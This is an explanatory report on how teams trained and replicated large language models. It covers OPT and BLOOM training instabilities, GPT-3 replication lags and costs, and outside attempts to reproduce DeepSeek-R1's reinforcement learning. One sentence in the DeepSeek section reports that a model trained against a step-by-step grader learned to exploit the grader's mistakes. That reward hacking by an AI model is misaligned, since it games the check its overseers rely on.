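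### How the second attempt survived

Lost processors, software errors and jobs that hung caused most of the first fifteen relaunches of launch 12. Then the instabilities came back. In the week after Thanksgiving, according to team notes quoted in *LLM training instability solution*, gradient overflows repeatedly drove the loss-scaling factor to its minimum and stopped the run. The engineers went back to earlier checkpoints several times, and occasionally the run got about 100 steps further before it failed in the same way.

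They then tried to get rid of Adam, the update rule that GPT-3 had used. Adam moves a parameter by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is normally a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 100, it swamps $\sqrt{v}$, and a learning rate 100 times higher cancels it out. If $m$ also has no memory of earlier steps, what remains is the learning rate times the current gradient. That is plain gradient descent, which the team could now test without installing a new update rule. After six launches they discovered that the setting meant to erase the memory had never taken effect, so the results were worthless. A test of the real method brought no improvement either, and they suspected that its learning rate had been too low.

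In their paper, Zhang and colleagues say only that they switched to the simpler method, the model quickly stopped improving, and they switched back. That is true, but a reader would not guess that six of the launches had tested something else.

From launch 12.42 on, the team mostly lowered the learning rate and tried again. The rate went from 0.00009 to GPT-3's 0.00006, then to 0.000054 and 0.00004, briefly back up to 0.00006, and then down to 0.000045 and 0.00003. The model reached 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, which adds up to the planned 300 billion tokens.

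With practice, the engineers got better at choosing where to restart, a skill their paper covers in one sentence. They noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the loss-scaling factor fell towards zero and the outputs of the last layer suddenly grew. So they looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank.

Teague recorded that the team settled most decisions by arguing them out rather than systematically, and that a companion model with 66 billion parameters was even less stable than the larger one. Zhang also said that not using bf16, which their processors supported, was an oversight.

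### BLOOM's failed rehearsal

Before BLOOM, the BigScience team spent several months trying to train a model with 104 billion parameters in fp16. Training kept diverging, and the team eventually considered the effort a complete failure.

They tried many remedies. Halving the learning rate from 0.00006 to 0.00003 helped for a while, but at step 11,500 the loss jumped and took about 2,000 steps to recover. They went back to earlier checkpoints and skipped the data around the trouble. They changed the random seed, which usually moved the problem somewhere else. They also tried a slower start and different ratios of width to depth.

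One cause they did find was in the starting weights. A setting called the standard deviation controls how far these random values spread around zero. Megatron-LM's default was 0.02. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, that was far too large for this model, which could not get beyond its first few thousand steps until the team noticed. They took a better value from a rule in an earlier paper,

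$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5d}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $d$ is the width of the model. With a width of 11,600 this gives 0.0059, and they used 0.006. The GPT-3 paper's reference to GPT-2 would not have helped them, because GPT-2's public code also uses 0.02. By contrast, the Megatron-LM script that Meta used was meant for a model of GPT-3's size and already had 0.006.

For the final model, with 176 billion parameters, the BigScience team switched to bf16, cleaned the data much more thoroughly, and added a step that rescales the numbers representing each token as they enter the network. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reports that the loss then spiked only once in the whole run and recovered within 200 steps. It attributes the earlier failure mainly to fp16 and to garbage in the data. That is plausible, but the team made all three changes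 at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

Some of this came from other engineers rather than from trial and error. Hugging Face, the company that led the project, reports that the Nvidia and Microsoft engineers who had trained a model with 530 billion parameters also advised against fp16. A Microsoft engineer, Olatunji Ruwase, wrote the software that let BLOOM train in bf16, and other Microsoft developers spent many weeks on the project, giving advice before and during the run. The GPT-3 paper did not offer that kind of help. The laser builders had got their help in much the same way, by visiting and telephoning.

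The two months before the training run were the hardest. The team got its A100 processors only at the last moment, and some faults appeared only when the program ran on all 48 servers, so testing on a few machines could not have exposed them. For example, the program would hang unless the engineers split the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups.

The run itself, on 384 processors from March to July 2022, went fairly smoothly. One or two processors failed each week, and the team had 32 spares. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of work on average. A bug in PyTorch (the general software library underneath) and full disks caused several longer stoppages, of five to ten hours. The engineers had allowed for such delays when they chose the size of the model, and they finished on time. Staff in Europe and on the west coast of Canada covered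 most of the day between them without anyone having to be on call.

### Two other models

GLM-130B suggests that the number format was not the only cause of failed training runs. Its developers at Tsinghua chose fp16 so that more kinds of processor could run the finished model, and they completed the training in 2022. Zeng and colleagues traced many collapses to the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers, where gradients early in training were far larger than anywhere else. They multiplied those gradients by 0.1, which made training much more stable. BigScience had also stabilized its model by changing this part of the network. According to a table in Huawei's developer documentation, GPT-3 was also trained in fp16, so the format made large runs harder but not impossible.

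GPT-NeoX-20B, which the volunteer group EleutherAI released in February 2022, was much smaller than GPT-3. Its developers, Black and colleagues, could not test many settings at full size, so they took most of them from the GPT-3 paper and chose a learning rate between those listed for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. The team already had working code and a cluster, so the paper's table of settings could replace many experiments.

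### Why does the loss spike?

Engineers learned to recover from loss spikes well before they could explain them. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, the loss spiked about 20 times at irregular intervals, although the smaller versions had trained without spikes. *LLM training instability solution* quotes the team's remedy, which was to restart about 100 steps before the spike and skip the next 200 to 500 batches. The loss did not spike again at the same place. Google's engineers concluded that spikes occurred only when particular batches coincided with a particular state of the model, so the data alone did not cause them. They wrote that the model cost too much to train for them to develop a more principled method.

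Bad data seems to make spikes more likely. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of one public collection because those parts made the gradients jump in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But Bekman and Foreman warn that the batch just before a spike often contains nothing unusual, because the trouble may have started many steps earlier. They also admit that "understanding" in their title mostly means recognising a pattern and knowing what usually helps.

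Later research explained part of it. In models trained on images and captions, spikes consistently came one to eight steps after Adam's running average $v$ had fallen behind the true size of the gradients. By the formula above, a $v$ that is too small makes the step larger. Suppose a gradient has been 1 for a long time and suddenly becomes 10. One of Adam's constants sets how much weight old values get in $v$. If it is 0.999, $v$ rises only from 1 to about 1.1, and dividing 10 by its square root gives a step about 9.5 times the usual size. If it is 0.95, $v$ rises to 5.95 and the step is about 4.1 times as large as usual. (Adam also smooths the gradient itself, which reduces both figures.) Brown and colleagues had reported using 0.95 for GPT-3 without saying what it protected against, and both the OPT and the BigScience engineers tried moving to that value when their training runs were in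 trouble.

Other researchers reproduced two kinds of instability in small models by raising the learning rate, which let them study these instabilities without a large cluster. The OPT and BigScience teams had no such method when they were training their models.

### How much could a reader of the GPT-3 paper have foreseen?

| Problem | What the GPT-3 paper offered | Did anyone find the cause? | What would have helped most |
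|---|---|---|---|
| Failing processors and servers | Nothing, since it reports no crashes | Usually only which machine was faulty | Better hardware, and money for spares |
| Overflow in fp16 | A credit for experiments with loss scaling | Yes | Hardware that supports bf16, and knowing to use it |
| OPT's learning rate too high | The rate that worked, but not what happens above it | In part | Skill, or money for more trials |
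| Starting weights too large in the 104-billion model | A reference to GPT-2 | Yes | Skill |
| Bug in OPT's tensor parallelism | Nothing | Yes | Skill, in the form of better tests |
| BLOOM's program hanging on 48 servers | Nothing | Hardly; the team found ways around it | Earlier access to the hardware |
| Loss spikes | Some protective settings, without the reasons | Seldom at the time | Money for controlled experiments |

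OpenAI could have filled some of these gaps with a paragraph. If it had tried learning rates above 0.00006 and they had failed, saying so might have saved Meta weeks. Other gaps had little to do with OpenAI's choices about what to publish. Its engineers used V100 processors, which do not support bf16, so they had no reason to recommend it. They could not have described the faults of a French supercomputer that did not yet have its A100s, or a bug in code that Meta had written itself. Zhang was surprised that the best settings seemed to differ between the V100 and the A100, and expected much of the team's experience with hardware faults to be useless on the next generation. Even a complete logbook from OpenAI would therefore have been partly out of date within two years.

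Skill and money are also harder to separate than the last column suggests. A team that can afford twenty full-sized trials does not need to know the right learning rate in advance. Meta's engineers had time for only one long run, so they could not make up the days lost to each mistake.

### What had changed by 2026

Developers have since automated much of the routine work. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 processors, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. They needed significant manual intervention only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time training. The hardware had also improved. Llama 3 restarted about once for every 300 weeks of processor time, compared with about once for every 80 for OPT. But Llama 3 used so many processors that restarting by hand would still have taken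 nearly all of a team's time.

Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) lists mostly unglamorous improvements: rigorous hardware testing, automatic detection and repair of faults, faster restarts and regular checkpoints. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes a program that checks the health of every server on Meta's research clusters every five minutes and passes the results to the system that assigns jobs. The OPT engineers had done much of this work by hand, at all hours.

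Loss spikes became easier to prevent. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its method limits the scores that determine how much one token draws on another, which the OPT team had also rescaled in launch 11.10. If the largest score in one part of the network exceeds 100, the program shrinks the two sets of weights that produce it. For example, it would halve both sets to reduce a score of 400 to 100. Moonshot published the method, so other developers can use it without first going through the failures that led to it.

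Spikes still occur, however, and the unrelated K2 Team needed its automatic restarts in 2026. New 8-bit number formats save still more memory, but the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes tests in which nearly all the language models trained this way became unstable, with gradients growing out of control before the loss jumped.

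Bugs in a team's own code are harder to automate away. In its 2025 training playbook, Hugging Face describes training SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters. The loss fell as expected, but after a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the planned total, the model was scoring worse on tests than it should have. The engineers found the fault in their tensor parallelism, the same part of the program where the OPT team had a bug four years earlier. Every processor used the same random seed to generate its share of the starting weights, so shares that should have been different were identical. The engineers corrected the seed and restarted the run from the beginning.

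Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) recommends a check for faults of this general kind. Whenever engineers update the underlying software, they run a short test with the same seed, data and starting weights as before, and the loss, gradient size and peak memory must match the earlier results exactly. This catches anything that changes the arithmetic, but it would have missed the SmolLM3 bug if the earlier results had come from code with the same fault. Hugging Face's engineers became suspicious because the new model was doing worse than their older, smaller model, which had trained properly.

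## How long did outside groups take to match published language models?

The best evidence of how much missing know-how held back outsiders in general is how long it took another group to match a model after its developer published it. The logbooks record only the trouble a few teams had.

Researchers have studied this delay most closely for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces nine language models through 2022. Diffusion here means the spread of models, code, data and methods from one group to others. Cottier gives two figures for how long others took to catch up with GPT-3, 7 months and 23 months, which don't conflict because they measure different things.

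### What counts as catching up?

DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, in December 2020, 7 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind kept the weights private and published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so someone following the literature would have put the lag at about 18 months. Meta finished training OPT-175B 19 months after GPT-3's publication and published it after 23. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, 7 months before publishing it. By that estimate, DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, and Meta finished training OPT-175B 27 months after.

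Gopher matched GPT-3's performance with a design of its own, while OPT-175B was a replication, a new model that Meta trained from scratch to GPT-3's design. Cottier counts a replication as successful if its scores are within 2% of the original's on the same tests. OPT-175B only just qualifies, because it was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests. Cottier admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that he chose it partly because Meta had called the two models comparable. With a threshold of 1%, he would have found no successful replications.

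Researchers had to apply to Meta to download OPT-175B, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of them could have obtained the weights. He was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3's publication, no model that anyone could download immediately was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Tsinghua's GLM-130B came close, but it also required approval.

A model that matches a published model's loss can still do worse on other measures. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine*, Thomas (2026) describes training models in the style of GPT-2. Some of these predicted text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but, after fine-tuning, did worse on a test of following instructions. Thomas thought the most likely cause was the amount of training data. OpenAI seems to have used far more than later theory recommends for a model of that size.

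### Five models and the groups that caught up

The table counts from the date on which OpenAI announced each model.

| OpenAI's model | First match by another group | First match with downloadable weights | What OpenAI had published about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019: 6 months | The same model | A paper and the smallest version of the model, but no training code and little about cleaning the data |
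| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, trained by December 2020: 7 months | OPT-175B, May 2022, for approved researchers: 23 months | A paper with the design and most settings, but no training code or weights |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023: 3 to 4 months | Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023: 12 months | A short announcement, and an earlier paper on a closely related model |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023: 9 months | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 16 months | A report of test scores that left out the model's size, data and training method |
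| o1, previewed September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 4 months | The same model | An announcement that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, with no recipe |

The evidence is best for GPT-2 and GPT-3. For the three later models, the dates come from the developers' announcements, and the evidence that a rival had caught up is mainly scores that the rival's own developer chose to publish. The evidence is weaker still for Claude, which was compared with ChatGPT mostly on how the two seemed in conversation. DeepSeek-R1 has some outside support from the research group Epoch AI, which describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost in a study listed on its *Open-weight models* page. Even so, four months is a high estimate of the gap, because OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, less than seven weeks before R1.

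A model's name can also cover several versions. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126.0 and the June version 121.8 on an index that combines many tests into one scale. A rival could therefore match the June version and still fall short of the March one.

The lags didn't grow as OpenAI published less, which suggests that a lack of published detail wasn't the main obstacle for outsiders. The wait for downloadable weights was 23 months for GPT-3, whose settings OpenAI had published, and 4 months for o1, about which it disclosed very little. Five cases can't settle the matter, though, because much else changed in those years. After ChatGPT, many more companies had the money and a reason to try.

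### Two student copies of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes but at first released only the smallest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months later. By then students at two universities had tried to build their own versions.

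Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimates that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800, and Google lent the processors for training. Leahy had never worked with that kind of processor or model. OpenAI had not released its training code, so Leahy was unsure how it had varied the learning rate and had to guess how it had joined separate texts. The Adam update rule needed too much memory, so Leahy substituted another. Other trouble came from Google's documentation, which described a way to link several processors that the underlying code did not support. Leahy spent hours looking for the fault elsewhere.

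Leahy's model matched GPT-2's design in most technical details, but Leahy later reported in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse. Leahy had planned to publish the weights but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

The other attempt came from Brown University. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling did the work. They took their code and nearly all their settings from Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to generate and detect fake news. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. The students rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit, without knowing whether their filters resembled OpenAI's, and tried unsuccessfully to contact the GPT-2 researchers. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the collections they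 tested.

Both projects had free computing and inexperienced builders, but the Brown students began with code and settings that had already trained a similar model. That may be why they did better, much as a working laser was a better guide than an article about one. Leahy also used a different update rule and different data, which could also explain some of the gap. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that withholding the model was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce it.

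### What GPT-3 cost, and what it cost to copy

Copying GPT-3 took far more computing power than a student could borrow. Cottier spent about 500 hours on his study and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He was 90% confident in each of the ranges below.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
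| Compute for the whole project, with trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier credits hardware with most of the sevenfold fall in the price of the final run. Meta's A100 processors could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s, and by 2022 the two cost about the same to rent.

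Cottier's totals for whole projects are a weak guide to the cost of missing know-how. They include the trials and failed runs that a team goes through when it lacks know-how, but he had no measurements of the totals. He assumed that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. (His totals come out at more than three times the final run, apparently because he combined whole ranges rather than single figures.) Meta's logbook allows a rough check. The days that the run lost cost up to $1.8 million, which could explain a large part of the difference between Cottier's two figures for OPT-175B.

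He also built a simple model of how money can replace skill. It puts the compute budget of a project at

$$B = \frac{K \, D \, c \, Q}{U}$$

where $Q$ is the number of operations in the final run and $c$ is the list price of one operation on a processor running at full speed. $D$ is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, $U$ is the fraction of full speed that it achieves, and $K$ is the computing for the whole project divided by the computing for the final run.

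Renting enough A100s at list price to perform GPT-3's training operations would cost about $0.8 million if the processors ran at full speed. A team that owns its processors, and so pays 30% of the list price, would need about $1 million if it ran them at half their full speed and used only as much computing for trials as for the final run. Cottier thinks only the top few laboratories could manage this. A team that rents at 63% of the list price, reaches 30% of full speed, and uses five times the computing of the final run in total would need about $8.6 million. Cottier thinks four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do this.

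The second budget is almost nine times the first. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about two, which has little to do with knowing how to train a model. The remaining factor of about four comes from wasting fewer trials and running the processors faster. Cottier chose inputs that seemed reasonable and was 70% confident that the conclusions were roughly right. If so, a team with some experience and several million dollars could have made up for most of what the GPT-3 paper left out.

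### Compute first, expertise second

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. He doesn't think data or ideas were major obstacles, since raw training text cost well under a million dollars to collect and most of the ideas became public. He estimates that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, but recognises that this ratio is weak evidence for his ranking. His range runs from 3 to 81, and salaries don't include the cost of finding people who can do the work or the years it takes them to learn it.

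He also estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months and Meta's OPT by about two weeks. He attributes the difference to Meta's greater resources and talent. Knowing all the settings of a model like GPT-3, he estimates, would save about 8% of the computing needed to replicate it, with a range of 1% to 20%. These are one researcher's guesses, but the estimated effects are small compared with a lag of 23 months.

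DeepMind and Google did not need the settings or the code because, Cottier argues, they already had the engineers, data and processors. In his view, they lacked conviction before GPT-3 because they had not seen how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that work on larger models had begun soon after Irving joined in October 2019, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". Google took longer, publishing PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3, in April 2022. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google had clearly had the resources even before OpenAI, though perhaps not the inclination. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work at both companies by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months.

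DeepMind's speed supports its staff's claim that they could have come first, though people at a laboratory that came second have some reason to say so. DeepMind had a better model within seven months, and it could hardly have assembled the staff and machinery from nothing in that time.

### Did EleutherAI fail, or stop?

EleutherAI had the least money of these groups, and its case is the hardest to interpret. Volunteers founded it in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). Most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Their model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*) believed it was the largest model with public weights that used all its parameters on every token. Cottier records the project as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3.

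EleutherAI may have stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice, so the lack of a larger model does not show that the group was unable to train one. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that the number of processors had become the limit and that with more of them the group could probably have replicated GPT-3. After reading Cottier's sceptical draft, Black put the probability at 40 to 50%. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, had donated the processors.

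The group existed to copy GPT-3, so choice can't fully explain the delay. But motivation probably played a part. Phang and colleagues write that volunteers often lost interest in a project, or delivered their share late or not at all. A company can pay people to keep working on a training run when it becomes tedious.

In March 2022 DeepMind published a result that made the size of the model less important. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. Their formula for the loss was

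$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is now the number of training tokens. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives a loss of about 2.00. Cottier calculated that 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would give the same loss with a third of the computing. (Models with equal loss can still differ on particular tasks.) EleutherAI had already trained a larger model than that. With enough text and computing, it could now hope to match GPT-3 without ever replicating it.

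### GPT-2 for the price of a dinner

Later improvements keep making a public result cheaper to reproduce. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, a public program for training small language models. Its *Leaderboard* records how quickly people can train a model to match the largest GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, using one server with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original in 2019, running 32 Google processors for a week.

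In January 2026 the record was 3.04 hours, which cost about $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By 9 March the record was 1.80 hours. At nanochat's rate of about $24 an hour, that costs $43, a thousandth of the original price. Apidog, a software vendor, lists a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40.

These prices cover only the successful run, not the experiments that found the settings. Users of the program don't have to repeat those experiments. The Brown students had benefited from Grover in the same way, but nanochat's users need to know even less, because they choose the number of layers and the program calculates the other main settings.

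Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for the fall. A related contest to reach a fixed loss with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 gives some idea of how much know-how contributed. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, by changing the training code. Each record came with the exact changes, so anybody could copy them. None of this knowledge was in the GPT-2 paper, because nobody had it in 2019.

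Even at this price, matching GPT-2 depends partly on luck. When Karpathy ran one version of nanochat seven times with the same settings, the average score beat GPT-2's, but three runs fell short. A newcomer whose only run fell short could easily have concluded that something was wrong.

### The gap in 2026

For current models, researchers usually measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI's most recent overall figure, published in May 2026, shows that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a gap of three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly.

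A change of one month is small compared with the uncertainty about any single model. Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI estimates its score at 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), released more than eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released three days after it.

The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched.

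A short lag is also easy to misread, because the best closed models may still be far ahead in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag for each open model by finding when a closed model first scored as high. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, matching the score GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

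None of these comparisons measures what a reader can learn from a paper alone, because developers of open models can also hire people from other companies, study released weights and train on the output of closed models. A four-month lag reflects all of that, along with whatever their researchers worked out independently.

### Tacit knowledge, compute, money or motive?

Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier counts 78 days for building and training the model, which puts the start of the project in October 2021, almost 17 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta published the model about four months after training ended. All the failures in the project's logbook occurred during those 78 days, so whatever Meta's engineers had to discover for themselves during the project took them weeks.

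During the first 17 months, engineers at Meta were training other models, and the OPT team began with settings from that work. Nvidia's A100s were also becoming available. In April 2021, researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere published methods for splitting a model across thousands of processors, together with the Megatron-LM code that Meta later used. Cottier points out that OpenAI had not released its own tools for this. Some of the delay may therefore have come from waiting for others to publish such tools, but we can't tell how much from the dates.

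The dates are more useful as an upper limit on how long a group took to learn what a paper left out. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, and the training run took 920 hours (38 days) of that, so anything DeepMind still had to learn after reading the paper took less than half a year. This limit applies only to DeepMind, which had been working on large models since 2019 and had the processors to train one. If a company started late because it saw no use for such a model, its lag is mostly due to that lack of interest.

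The lag can also be measured only for groups that succeeded. When Cottier asked Leahy, by then one of EleutherAI's founders, about other attempts to replicate GPT-3, Leahy knew of two more, and Cottier judged that neither had succeeded. Cottier also could not rule out that intelligence agencies had built models in secret. The published lags come from organisations that had or acquired enough know-how to finish, so they may understate how long the missing knowledge would delay other groups.

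## What did readers of the DeepSeek-R1 paper still have to work out?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model. Many outside teams tried to repeat the training, and several published what went wrong. DeepSeek gave a fuller account eight months later, so we can now compare what the first paper left out with what readers had worked out themselves.

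### What OpenAI had disclosed about o1

R1 followed OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out a chain of thought (a long passage of intermediate reasoning) before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 and mainly reported its test scores. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

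OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Two graphs showed the AIME score rising steadily with more computing, both during training and while the model answered. The announcement left out the algorithm, the training problems, and how OpenAI scored the attempts. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

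Other developers therefore knew that some form of reinforcement learning worked very well, but not which form. Researchers had already proposed several, including training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers, much as AlphaGo searches through moves in the game of Go.

### What the DeepSeek paper added

DeepSeek tried grading individual steps of reasoning and searching a tree of possible texts, and its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains why it gave up both. The steps were hard to define and grade, and the trained model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The tree was too large to search well. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* describes failed attempts, and its short section on them may have saved readers months of work.

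DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It gave a pretrained model questions whose answers a program could check, and rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for using the required format. The program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran code written for programming problems on test cases. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024.

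R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

DeepSeek's update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers and the program gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

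$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers and they earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training then makes every token of the first and last answers a little more likely and every token of the other two a little less likely. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

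Two other parts of the rule keep training stable. Training updates the model several times on each set of answers, so the model drifts from the version that generated them. A clip stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has changed by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old value. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The January paper prints both symbols without their values and omits the learning rate and the number of answers per question. DeepSeek did not release its training code or data.

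### A score of 30 instead of 47

DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. Outsiders could download the same starting model and aim for the same score.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attempt by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their first run with plain GRPO reached only 30. They then made five changes, listed in order in the table.

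| Change | What it does | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit, which the plain version had punished | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Raises the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises length gradually, from 16,384 tokens up to the limit of 20,480 | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Weights every token equally, instead of every answer | 42 |
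| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The reason for Clip-Higher is easy to miss in the formula. With a clip of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, since its limit would be 1.08, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unusual choices that turn out well therefore gain very little, and the model's answers become more and more alike, as Yu and colleagues saw in their early runs. Dynamic sampling deals with questions that the model gets right on every attempt. These contribute nothing to the update, and they become more common as the model improves.

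The gains in the table depend partly on the order of the changes. The final three-point lead over DeepSeek is small, equal to about one of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the two teams sampled answers with different settings. The gap between 30 and 47 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Yu and colleagues released their code and training problems, and reported that they monitored the reward and the length and variety of the answers during a run. They warned that the final reward on the training problems was often a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. They also found that changes they had good reason to expect would help often had other effects. Other teams had reported similar trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

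### What DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature*

In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* with much longer supplementary material, which included settings for the run that Yu and colleagues had tried to match.

| Setting | DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
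| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| Penalty for drift | 0.001, with a new reference copy every 400 steps | None |
| Training questions | Mathematics, code and science | 17,000 in mathematics |

The two teams' values match in the first three rows of the table, although DeepSeek had published none of these numbers when Yu and colleagues chose theirs. An experienced team could evidently guess them. If the first DAPO run also used these values, they can't explain its low score.

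The length limit is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek's limit was 60% higher, so fewer of its answers would have exceeded it. Yu and colleagues gained six points just by ignoring answers that were too long. But the two runs also used different questions and may have differed in length, and DeepSeek's list of settings for this run does not give the clip range. It is still unclear how DeepSeek reached 47 with what appears to be plain GRPO.

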